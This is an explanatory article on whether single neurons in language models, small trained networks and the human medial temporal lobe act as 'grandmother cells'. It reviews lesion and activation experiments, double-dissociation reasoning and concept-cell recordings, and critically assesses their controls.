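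One problem with this score is that it doesn't compare the entity with other entities, so a neuron that responded strongly to every famous name would score highly for all of them. This didn't happen in practice, since the 200 entities have 197 different top neurons.

The other is that the search used only two prompts per entity, and two numbers can be close together by luck. A neuron with z values of 3.00 and 3.02 would score about 900, higher than both neurons in the example. Luck can't explain most of the results, though. When the researchers repeated the search in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of their main model with further training, 190 of the 200 entities had the same top neuron. A chance match between two activations would probably not have survived the extra training.

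In the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in the first six of its 28 layers (layers 0 to 5). The only two exceptions were the neurons for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also everyday words. This suggests that the neurons help identify whom or what a name refers to before later layers retrieve the facts.

### Removing a signal and reversing it

To test whether the model needed these neurons, the researchers multiplied each one's activation by a number that they gradually lowered from 1 to −3. They measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity, compared with how it handled unfamiliar names. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut the recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which required a substantial loss specific to the entity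 without a general breakdown of the model. Neurons for places passed more often (56 of 82) than neurons for people (26 of 48).

Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 has a much larger effect than setting it to zero. Suppose later layers identify a text as being about Obama from 10 units of signal, 2 from the Obama neuron and 8 from other neurons. Setting the Obama neuron to zero leaves 8 units. Multiplying it by −3 turns its 2 into −6, which leaves only 2 units in total. The neuron would then seem to carry four-fifths of the signal when it carried only one-fifth.

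Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 is extreme on the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where 1 is a neuron's normal activation and −1 is its activation on a contrasting input. If the neuron's activation is zero for everyone else, then zeroing it is a dose of −1, and multiplying it by −3 is a dose of −7. They found that their simple law for how other units respond held only between −1 and 1, where activations naturally fall.

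The recall score at zero would settle this, but Yona and colleagues report scores only for −3. Their result shows that these neurons *can* disrupt recall of one entity, but not that merely removing the neuron, as the surgeon removes cells in Lettvin's story, would stop the model from recalling Obama.

The Trump control is also a weaker test than it appears. If the Obama neuron's activation is near zero on text about Trump, multiplying it by −3 keeps it near zero, so the model's output about Trump is bound to stay the same. The control confirms that the neuron is selective between these two men, but setting the neuron to a fixed value on every prompt would have been a harder test.

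Even so, the control rules out one serious alternative, that the neuron helps the model recall facts about people in general. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, while it answered questions about capital cities. This cut its preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%. But giving the same neurons the values they had on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activations hardly varied from question to question. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions. It helped the model answer, but there was no sign that it carried information about Paris or any other city. Multiplying a neuron like that by −3 would have damaged recall of Trump as well as Obama.

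Other experiments have found large effects from single neurons without such extreme values. Yavuz also gave three small models questions that need an intermediate step, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying in activations from a simpler question, whose answer is the intermediate step, could make a model prefer that step as its answer. A single neuron was enough in 8 of 32 cases. The rest took two to eight neurons, or did not switch even with all 12 that Yavuz tried. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, the neurons that carried more than half of a true-or-false verdict were also set only to the values they had on the opposite statement. Some entity neurons would therefore quite plausibly still matter a lot under a gentler lesion.

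### Putting Obama back

The activation test is more convincing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with an X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's internal state at the X to its average over many entities. This average marks X as an entity without identifying which one. They then switched on the Obama neuron at that position and checked whether the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

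They ran this on the 131 neurons that had passed the lesion test, with two questions for each entity. Given the real name, the model passed on only 109 of the 262 questions, so they used those 109 to judge the neurons:

| What the model received at the X | Questions passed |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity and a different entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity and the right neuron | 63.3% |

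Switching on a group of neurons instead of one barely helped. Of the 79 entities with at least one usable question, 41 passed with a single neuron and 42 with a group.

Yona and his co-authors chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, picking the best of nine settings. The new activation was

average + α × (normal value for the entity − average)

with α between 1 and 200. If a neuron averages 1 and normally reaches 10 for Obama, an α of 8 sets it to 73 and an α of 200 sets it to 1,801. The highest settings are far outside anything the model would produce by itself, and trying nine settings gives each neuron nine chances to succeed. But nine independent chances at 1.8% each would produce a success only about 15% of the time, so the choice of strength is not enough to explain 63.3%.

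More worryingly, the neuron may just promote words associated with the entity. Switching on a Madrid neuron might make "Spain" more likely whatever the question was, and "Spain" would often be right. The wrong-neuron control can't detect this. A better check would be to ask many different questions about each entity and see whether the answer changes with the question, but two per entity is too few. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that scores based only on the first token may reflect this kind of priming.

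### One neuron, two names

A grandmother cell should respond to the same person under any name or spelling. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led the search to the same neuron in layer 2. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, and so did "Paris" written in several scripts. These results make it unlikely that the neurons only detect particular strings of letters, though there are just three examples.

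There is independent evidence that language models link different names for the same thing. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues examined whether mentions of the same entity cluster together in the internal states of five models, separate from mentions of other entities, and found that the models distinguish entities effectively. However, such clusters can exist without a neuron dedicated to each entity.

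The claim that each neuron is exclusive to one entity is harder to defend, because the study's list assigns the same neuron to Troy and Helen of Troy, another to Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and a third to Japan and the Empire of Japan. Madrid and Atlético passed the lesion test, so reversing their shared neuron impaired recall of both. The neuron shared by Troy and Helen of Troy passed only for Troy.

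Other closely related pairs on the list have separate neurons, including New York and New York City, *Alien* and *Aliens*, and Jesus and Jesus in Islam. Relatedness alone therefore does not seem to explain the shared neurons, even though concept cells in the human brain also respond to associated people. In each of the three pairs that share a neuron, both names end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token of each name. New Mexico is the only other name on the list that ends in another entity's full name, and it does not share a neuron with Mexico. The simplest explanation is that the search sometimes finds a neuron for the last word of a name rather than the whole name. In that case, the neuron found for both Madrid and Atlético may be a real Madrid neuron, and Atlético has no neuron of its own.

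The count of three shared neurons among 200 entities is also likely an underestimate, because the list covers a tiny part of the model's knowledge and includes only the top neuron for each entity. The first six layers have about 19,000 neurons each, or 114,000 in total, and they must process grammar and ordinary words as well as names. The model cannot have a separate neuron there for every person, place and film in its training data. This fits the finding that famous entities were more likely to have a reliable neuron.

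*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) used a different method and also found that concepts share neurons. It searched for sets of neurons that could steer a model towards a chosen concept. The sets for different concepts overlapped, especially when the concepts were related.

### Other models

Yona and his co-authors repeated the tests on six more models. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, with 123 neurons passing the lesion test, but it is hardly an independent case because it started from the same weights. Models from other families did much worse:

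| Model | Entities that passed the lesion test | Also passed the activation test | Passed both, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

This activation test judged each entity by how probable the right answer became, so its counts differ from those for the 79 entities above. In the last four models, misspellings, acronyms and translations led back to the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. In OLMo-7B, the best of the four, the lesion also lowered recall of the control entity. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as the main one, had intermediate results. Its top neurons were again in early layers, but their effects were weaker. The usual comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy enough that the researchers added one between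 London and Paris.

Even in the most favourable model, more than 60% of famous entities had no neuron that passed both tests. Yona et al. suggest the training data may explain why Qwen2.5 stands out, but they did not test this. No other team appears to have published a direct replication by early December 2026, so the main result still depends on one model and one set of questions.

### Neurons that finish a Sudoku

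A much clearer case comes from a model trained only on Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles written as sequences of moves. It filled in 97.5% of new grids correctly.

The researchers looked at the easiest kind of move, where the digits already on the board leave only one possibility for a square. They searched the last MLP layer for neurons whose average activation was much higher when a particular square had only one possible digit than when it had several. They found 91 such neurons, one for each of 71 squares and two for each of the other 10.

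To test the neurons, the researchers took 1,000 boards on which two squares were ready to be filled and set the neuron or neurons for one square to their average activation. The score for that square's correct digit fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 59 percentage points. The score for the other square's correct digit rose by 0.66. This comparison is a good control because both measurements come from the same board and the same run of the model, and the lesion used an ordinary value instead of a reversed one.

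Each of these neurons raises the scores of all nine digits for its square almost equally, so it doesn't store the answer, for example that the middle square must be a 7. Before the last MLP layer runs, the model already ranks the correct digit first among the nine in 98.77% of cases. If the 7 has a score of 9 and the other digits in that square have scores of 2, adding 11 to all of them gives 20 and 13. The 7 still leads by the same margin, but it now outscores moves in other squares.

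The neuron therefore represents something like "this square is ready", and earlier layers determine which digit belongs there. The 59-point fall also overstates how much silencing the neuron harms puzzle solving, because most of the lost probability goes to the other square, which is equally correct to fill next.

These 91 neurons come closer to the localist ideal than anything in the larger language models because they are selective and have a large effect on one square and almost none on the other. Conditions were also unusually favourable, since the board has only 81 squares, the last MLP layer has 3,456 neurons, and the model only handles Sudoku.

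## Lesions to small groups of units

Few networks contain neurons with roles as clear-cut as those in the Sudoku model. Removing one unit from a large network usually does little, but removing a small, well-chosen group can destroy one ability and leave others almost intact. For example, removing 20 of 512 units from VGG-16 destroyed its ability to recognize ski resorts. The difference arises partly because units are redundant and partly because each unit usually supplies only a small share of the signal behind an answer.

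Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, measured how much each hidden unit contributed to the output in small networks that had learned simple rules with a few exceptions. An output unit adds up contributions from the hidden units, some positive and some negative. In networks with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total, so losing one could change the answer completely. Very few were that large in networks with 100 hidden units. Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before single units stop acting as "modules". The large effects of single-unit lesions in tiny networks, such as the digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to the effects in larger ones.

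Suppose an output is on when its total input is at least 2.2, and 20 hidden units contribute 0.3 each, for a total of 6. Removing any 12 of them leaves 2.4, so the output stays on. Removing a 13th leaves 2.1, and the output turns off. If other outputs depend on other units, the lesion turns off only this one. But the 20 units are interchangeable and none of them is necessary, so losing a single output after a group lesion is little evidence about any one unit in the group.

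### Double dissociation

If a lesion impairs task A and spares task B, task A may simply be harder, in which case almost any damage would affect it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, which adds a lesion with the opposite effect, as with the LSTM's singular and plural units. They have traditionally taken this pattern as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each task. Bullinaria gives the example of two patients with reading disorders:

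| Patient | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 36% | 55% |
| PW | 67% | 13% |

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, found that damage to a network could impair concrete words more than abstract ones, or the reverse, even though the network had no separate parts for reading each. The same pattern in people therefore doesn't show that the brain has such parts. The network pronounced 40 words from their meanings, represented as patterns over 98 features. A set of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning layer and helped it settle on the right pattern. These units helped most with concrete words, which had more features, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections from the letters.

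Cutting connections from the letters mostly harmed performance on abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly harmed performance on concrete ones. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but to different degrees. *Commentary on Thomas* notes that someone applying standard reasoning to these results would wrongly infer a module for each kind of word.

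The effects also varied from lesion to lesion. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* reports that damage at either site could produce either deficit. Plaut therefore warned against drawing conclusions from single patients. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that some double dissociations come from the two tails of a bell curve. If you damage a network at random a thousand times, a few lesions will hurt task A much more than task B, and a few will do the reverse. Anyone who sees only those few will mistakenly conclude that the network has two separate modules.

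Bullinaria accepts Plaut's simulations but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", since the two sites did contribute differently. In large networks with no such division of labour, random damage usually produced only single dissociations, with regular items surviving longer than exceptions. A double dissociation did occur in one contrived case, where exceptions appeared about 30 times as often as regular items in training. Light damage then mostly destroyed regular items, and heavy damage mostly destroyed exceptions. Averaging over many lesions of equal size guards against both problems. A double dissociation that survives these controls is good evidence that two groups of units have different roles, though each group may still contribute to both tasks.

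### Faces and objects

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, looked for such groups in a network that recognised both faces and objects. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, which reuses the network, describes it as a VGG16 with a single output layer for 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object, so nothing in its design separated the two tasks.

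Training still separated face recognition from object recognition. Removing the filters that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition and largely spared object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the opposite. This double dissociation between tasks doesn't imply a filter for any one person, and the face filters together have to distinguish 1,714 people. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees.

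In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) gave every unit in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that handles video, sound and text, a position on a flat sheet. To encourage specialised groups to form in one place, they trained the model further using a score that increased when neighbouring units responded alike. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed clusters selective for faces, bodies, scenes or objects, although this training used no category labels.

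Suppressing the 10% most face-selective units in the model's vision section reduced its accuracy on faces to nearly zero but mostly preserved its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units selective for those other categories barely affected its accuracy on faces. Pushing 15% of the face units towards their face response made the model report a face in nearly every picture.

The 339 units that the researchers identified with their face test preferred faces only weakly, with a d′ of 0.36, so their responses to faces and to other things must have overlapped heavily. Weakly selective units can evidently have a large effect as a group.

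AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the units by subtracting the difference between their average response to faces and their average response to everything else, rather than by setting them to zero. If a unit averages 5 on faces and 2 on other things, subtracting 3 turns a typical face response into a typical non-face response. On a picture of a chair, it lowers the response from 2 to −1. The lesion therefore adds evidence against a face, which is misleading only when the picture shows a face. This makes the lesion likely to spare the other categories, so fixing the units at one neutral value would be a fairer test of necessity.

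The clusters need not be modules either. Bullinaria points out that damage to different parts of the visual cortex impairs different parts of the visual field, a double dissociation within one continuous map.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

The largest study of this kind, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026), tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

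Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". For each neuron, the researchers calculated

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.2, it scores 0.4. A neuron that distinguishes the two sentences but doesn't affect the verb scores zero. Han and colleagues added up the scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

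The attribution score is only an estimate, so they checked it with lesions. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a different task, replaced their activations with the ones they would have had on the alternative question. Across all pairs of tasks, this lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

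| Domain of the lesioned neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.46 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, but the other three were.

These losses overstate what the models lose when the neurons are silenced, because activations from the alternative question push the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers also tried ordinary lesions in Qwen2.5-32B, replacing activations with zeros or averages. The loss within language fell from 19.6 points to 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with averages. Within formal reasoning, it fell from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zeros and 8.0 with averages. The damage outside each domain stayed below 1 point,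 so the specialisation remained even though the effects were much smaller.

The selectivity of the damage also depends on the size of the group. When Han and colleagues lesioned the top 0.05% of neurons in the same model, the performance loss within a domain was about 13 times the loss outside it. When they lesioned the top 5%, the ratio was only 2.6, and tasks in other domains lost 16.6 points. The specialised neurons are therefore few, with no sharp boundary between them and the neurons that many tasks share.

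Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which might be enough to make them share neurons. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, which answered both versions of a question correctly 77% of the time on language tasks but only 3% to 9% in the other domains. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions. Its top neurons separated language from the other domains but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers conclude that the finer divisions appear only in models that can do the tasks.

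This control is reasonable but limited, because GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and the comparison covered only which neurons the tasks shared, without any lesions. A direct test of wording is more convincing. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons in the large models recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping them by the similarity of their questions scored at most 0.39.

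### Chinese neurons and English neurons

A study from the same month gives researchers reason to be careful about how they choose neurons. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, they looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, set the top ones to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted new sentences in each language.

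Neurons were ranked by activation times gradient, which estimates how much the model's predictions depend on each one. Removing the "Chinese" neurons hurt performance on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, average surprisal (how improbable each token is under the model) rose by 10.7 nats on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. But removing the "English" neurons hurt performance on English significantly more than on Chinese in only five models, so only those five showed a double dissociation.

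Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons in nine of the models by how much more active they were in one language than in the other. Chinese and English now each passed in seven of the nine. By these counts the asymmetry disappeared, although they describe it as reversed. Either way, the result depended on the ranking method, and a researcher who had used only one ranking would have attributed it to the models.

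One result held in all 17 models under the original ranking. Wu and colleagues added the extra damage to Chinese from removing Chinese neurons to the extra damage to English from removing English neurons, and the sum was always significantly above zero. But a positive sum does not require both lesions to be selective. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were +8.8 for Chinese and −4.2 for English, which add up to +4.6 even though removing the "English" neurons seemed to do more harm to Chinese. (With only 12 test sentences per language, that −4.2 was indistinguishable from zero.)

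The audit does not contradict the 46-task study, because that study separated grammar from reasoning, not one language from another. It does expose a gap, since Han and colleagues varied the number of neurons they lesioned and the replacement values, but used only one method to rank the neurons. Their main result would be stronger if it held under a different ranking method.

### What the groups contain

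A specialised group can have a distributed code inside it. For example, one copy of the six-unit toy code could represent four animals, and a second copy could represent four vehicles. Removing the whole animal copy eliminates every animal and spares every vehicle, and removing the vehicle copy does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, although no unit in either copy is dedicated to a single animal or vehicle.

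Removing a whole block of units would give the same result whether the block had one dedicated unit per animal or represented each animal across many units. Lesions to whole groups therefore can't settle the grandmother cell question, which depends on what each unit in the group does.

The evidence suggests that related tasks share some neurons. The overlap figures in the 46-task study imply that two tasks in the same domain had, on average, about 23% of their top neurons in common, compared with about 6% for tasks in different domains. Even tasks in the same domain therefore had mostly different top neurons on average.

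Wu and colleagues also tested single neurons for concepts such as Paris. When they fixed the activation of the most selective neuron, the text got worse and did not bring up the concept, whereas adding a direction that spanned many units steered a story towards the Eiffel Tower. In one representative model, the most selective neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them, but about 2 on new ones. Yona and colleagues had more success with single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the 17 models.

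## Grandmother cells in the brain and how far the comparison holds

The best-known candidates for grandmother cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Researchers can record from them because some people with severe epilepsy need electrodes there for a week or so to show surgeons where their seizures begin. A few of these neurons respond to only one of the dozens of famous people a patient is shown. But each neuron probably also responds to things the experiment has no time to show, and the patient could probably recognise that person without that neuron.

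### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. When a picture triggered a response, they later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same subject. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

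The electrodes picked up 993 signals. Of these, 343 came from single neurons, and each of the rest combined the activity of several neurons that the software could not separate. A response counted only if it was more than five standard deviations above the signal's resting level, and 132 signals responded to at least one picture. Of those, 51 responded to different pictures of the same thing, which was a person in 38 cases, a landmark in six, an animal in five and a food in two.

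One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It was otherwise almost silent, but fired about five times in the 0.3 seconds when its response was strongest. None of the other 80 pictures produced a significant response, not even those of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in costume as Catwoman and her written name. Eight of the 132 signals responded both to pictures of a person or thing and to the written name.

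These neurons seem to respond to what the patient recognises rather than to how the picture looks. One signal responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in India, and the patient had taken both for the Opera House. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes a similar test with blends of Whoopi Goldberg's and Bob Marley's faces. A neuron tuned to Goldberg responded strongly when the patient saw the blend as Goldberg, but not when they saw it as Marley.

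In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, Quian Quiroga and two co-authors report that the Aniston neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, when they repeated the experiment the next day with more pictures related to Aniston. Another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*, and another to Quian Quiroga and other researchers who had worked with the patient. Quian Quiroga and his co-authors prefer the term "concept cells" for neurons that respond to a concept however it appears and sometimes to closely related ones.

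### From 90 pictures to 10,000 things

Quian Quiroga and his colleagues did not claim to have found neurons that respond to only one thing. Some of the signals they recorded responded to two people, and half an hour was enough to show pictures of only a tiny fraction of what a person knows. They also found pictures that triggered responses quickly, which they thought would be unlikely if each neuron responded to only one thing.

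Suppose a patient knows 10,000 things and each neuron responds to exactly one of them. An experimenter who records 42 neurons and shows 88 pictures should then find 42 × 88 / 10,000, or about 0.4 responsive neurons per session. The actual average was 7.9, so either each neuron responds to many things or the experimenters happened to choose pictures that matched the neurons they were recording.

In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this into an estimate. They defined sparseness, *a*, as the probability that a neuron responds to a randomly chosen stimulus. For a grandmother cell in a brain that knows U things, *a* is 1/U. If every value of *a* is equally likely beforehand, and a neuron responds to *s* of S pictures, the probability density for *a* is

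f(a) = (S + 1) × [S! / (s! (S − s)!)] × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

The average of this distribution is (s + 1) / (S + 2). A neuron that responds to one of 100 pictures therefore has an expected sparseness of about 2%. A neuron that responds to none of them still has an expected sparseness of about 1%, which would mean responding to 100 things out of 10,000. One neuron provides too little data for a reliable estimate, so Waydo and his co-authors combined the neurons within each session. They used 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients.

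On average, an estimated 0.54% of neurons in the medial temporal lobes respond to a given picture. These lobes contain about a billion neurons, so a typical picture would activate around 5 million of them. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of those things.

Waydo and colleagues consider this an upper bound. Most neurons near an electrode stay silent, so nobody counts them, and the pictures showed things the patients knew well, which probably evoke more responses. The Scientific American article suggests that the number of neurons per concept could be 10 or 100 times smaller, perhaps close to the 18,000 in Lettvin's joke. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the unresponsive neurons may have nothing to do with recognising things. Leaving out half of them raised the estimate to 0.9%.

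A bigger problem is the assumption that all the neurons are equally sparse. At a sparseness of 0.54%, an average session should have produced 15.9 responsive signals, twice as many as it did. This gap suggests that the responses came from fewer neurons, each responding to more pictures, although the researchers thought their model fitted the data very well.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the assumption on a later set of recordings, by Mormann and colleagues. They needed only a count of how many neurons had responded to no pictures, to one, to two and so on. If group *i* makes up a share f_i of all neurons and has sparseness α_i, the share of neurons that respond to exactly *k* of S pictures should be

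Σ_i f_i × [S! / (k! (S − k)!)] × α_i^k × (1 − α_i)^(S − k)

A single group fitted the counts extremely badly. Two groups fitted those from the hippocampus well:

| Group | Share of neurons | Sparseness | Things per neuron, if the patient knows 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More responsive | 7% | 2.6% | 260 |
| Nearly silent | 93% | 0.1% | 10 |

The average sparseness is about 0.28%, close to the earlier estimates, but very few neurons are near that average. These figures also show that a short experiment can be misleading. With 100 pictures, 93% of the more responsive neurons would respond at least once, compared with fewer than 10% of the nearly silent ones. But among neurons that responded to exactly one picture, about six in seven would belong to the nearly silent group.

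The neurons that look like grandmother cells are probably much more selective than the average of 50 to 150 things implies. Ten things are still more than one, although ten related things might count as one if you call *Friends* a single concept. Scientific American concedes that the argument becomes semantic at this point.

### The exchange of 2009 and 2010

Supporters of distributed models had long presented them as more biologically realistic than localist ones. Bowers's 2009 article challenged this claim, citing repeated recordings of neurons whose activity is meaningful by itself, like that of units in a localist model. He argued that a few additional responses did not rule out this interpretation, since localist units have them too.

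Bowers also suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in the estimate might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland showed that this can't be right. Sparseness, *a*, is calculated over distinct things, so if each neuron represented only one of the *U* things a person knows, *a* would equal 1/*U*. Even the low estimate of 0.2% would then mean that a person knows at most 1 / 0.002 = 500 things, which is far too few.

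They also argued that selective neurons are not evidence against distributed models. Such models learn whatever code suits the task. If similar inputs need similar outputs, many units tend to be active together. But similar words or faces can mean unrelated things, and a sparser code prevents them from interfering with one another. A distributed network might therefore develop quite selective units for faces without dedicating any of them to one person.

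Their best argument, though, concerns what "one thing" means. They imagine Bowers eating a particular piece of toast on the morning of 28 February 2009. He had never seen it before, so no neuron could already have been dedicated to it, and a localist has to say that he recognised it with a neuron for toast in general. But toast can be white or brown, burnt or pale, with butter or with Marmite, and however many kinds of toast the localist gives their own neurons, some further difference will matter on some occasion. If each remembered piece has its own neuron instead, recognising a new piece takes contributions from many neurons, so the knowledge is distributed.

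This is a serious problem for the claim that localist neurons account for all recognition, but less so for the more modest claim that some familiar things have dedicated neurons. A grandmother is a better candidate than a piece of toast because she is a unique individual whom a person sees repeatedly.

Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who had worked on the Aniston neuron, also replied to Bowers. In *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), they praised him for bringing psychological models and recordings together, but they approached the question through sparseness. Sparseness can be estimated from a sample, whereas proving that a neuron responds to only one thing would mean testing every other thing the patient knows.

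In a 2020 commentary on Barwich, Asim Roy argues that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same, because both respond selectively to a complex concept across sight and sound. Roy adds that a concept cell cannot belong to a population code, since its activity has a meaning of its own. That doesn't follow, because you can learn a good deal from a single neuron that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow and still need other neurons to know which of the two is on the screen.

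By 2019 Bowers was complaining that researchers test grandmother cells with the wrong stimuli. He repeats in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the theory is about how the brain codes familiar items and that nobody ever proposed neurons for novel faces. If a monkey's neurons respond in a distributed way to strangers, that is weak evidence about how they would respond to a cage-mate. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to the human recordings, which mostly used celebrities, landmarks and other things the patients knew.

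### Recordings from larger groups of neurons

Newer studies have examined what many of these neurons encode together. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 signals from 25 patients as they looked at 100 pictures in ten categories. A program trained to identify a picture's category from the patterns of activity could also classify pictures it had not been trained on.

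This is hard to explain with a strict one-thing-per-neuron code. If one set of neurons responded only to lions and another only to tigers, the two patterns would be no more alike than those for a lion and a trumpet, and the program would have nothing to generalise from. Some neurons must respond to several members of a category, or at least respond partially to them, as localists allow.

*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) reports a similar result from 721 neurons in 24 people. Its program identified five categories of picture from information spread over many of the neurons, each of which contributed only at certain moments. This is only limited evidence against concept cells, because a set of neurons could represent a category such as "animal" in a distributed way and still be quite specific about individual animals, like the letter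 layer in the 1981 reading model.

The neurons may also encode episodes more than concepts. Magyar and Collins point out that a neuron that responds to a person could instead represent a memory in which that person appears. Earlier evidence that the human hippocampus codes episodes sparsely came from one research group using one task. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) examined the question in another group's recordings, which involved a different task and different material.

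### What happens when the neurons are missing

All of this evidence is about what neurons respond to. The closest thing to a decisive lesion is a 1953 operation in which a surgeon removed the hippocampus and adjoining regions from both sides of a patient's brain to stop his seizures. The patient, known as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories but could still recognise people and objects he knew from before the operation.

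H.M. had lost much of the region where concept cells are found, so losing these cells evidently doesn't stop people from recognising what they already know. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch likewise think the Aniston neuron was not necessary for recognising Aniston or remembering who she was, and believe such neurons help to form new memories about her. The neurons are therefore not grandmother cells under the definition based on loss, however selective they are. Plaut and McClelland had already objected that neurons in the hippocampus have little bearing on a theory about visual recognition.

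Grandmother cells for recognition might still exist elsewhere, such as in the inferior temporal cortex, which handles complex shapes. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective neurons exist but doubt that they do anything. They describe three ways such neurons could be wired:

- In a dead end, they receive signals but send none to the neurons that control behaviour, like a unit with a selectivity of 1 and no outgoing weights.
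- In a bottleneck, nearly all the signals that let you greet your grandmother pass through them, so losing them would be a disaster.
- In an integrated arrangement, they send signals alongside many less selective neurons, which can do the job without them.

Thomas and French favour the integrated arrangement. Their main evidence is an earlier study by Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels, which used recordings from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that had learned to tell pictures of trees from pictures of other things. A program given the neurons' responses identified the kind of picture correctly 83% of the time. Its accuracy did not fall significantly when the 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to other things were left out, but it fell much further without 49 neurons that responded to both and more strongly to one.

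The researchers removed these neurons from the program's input, not from a monkey. The result shows that the other neurons contained enough information, but not that the monkey's brain used them. Donnelly and Roegiest's test of the sentiment neuron had the same limitation. The 57 neurons were also poor candidates for grandmother cells, since none of them responded to every picture in its category. Thomas and French suggest that the neurons did badly because each responded to so few pictures.

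They also argue from patients with brain damage. If a small group of neurons were essential for recognising one person, damage should occasionally destroy that group and spare the rest. They know of no patient who lost only the ability to recognise one familiar person or object. A review of 79 people with selective losses found that most had trouble with living things, sometimes more narrowly with animals or with fruit and vegetables, but none was unable to recognise just one familiar thing.

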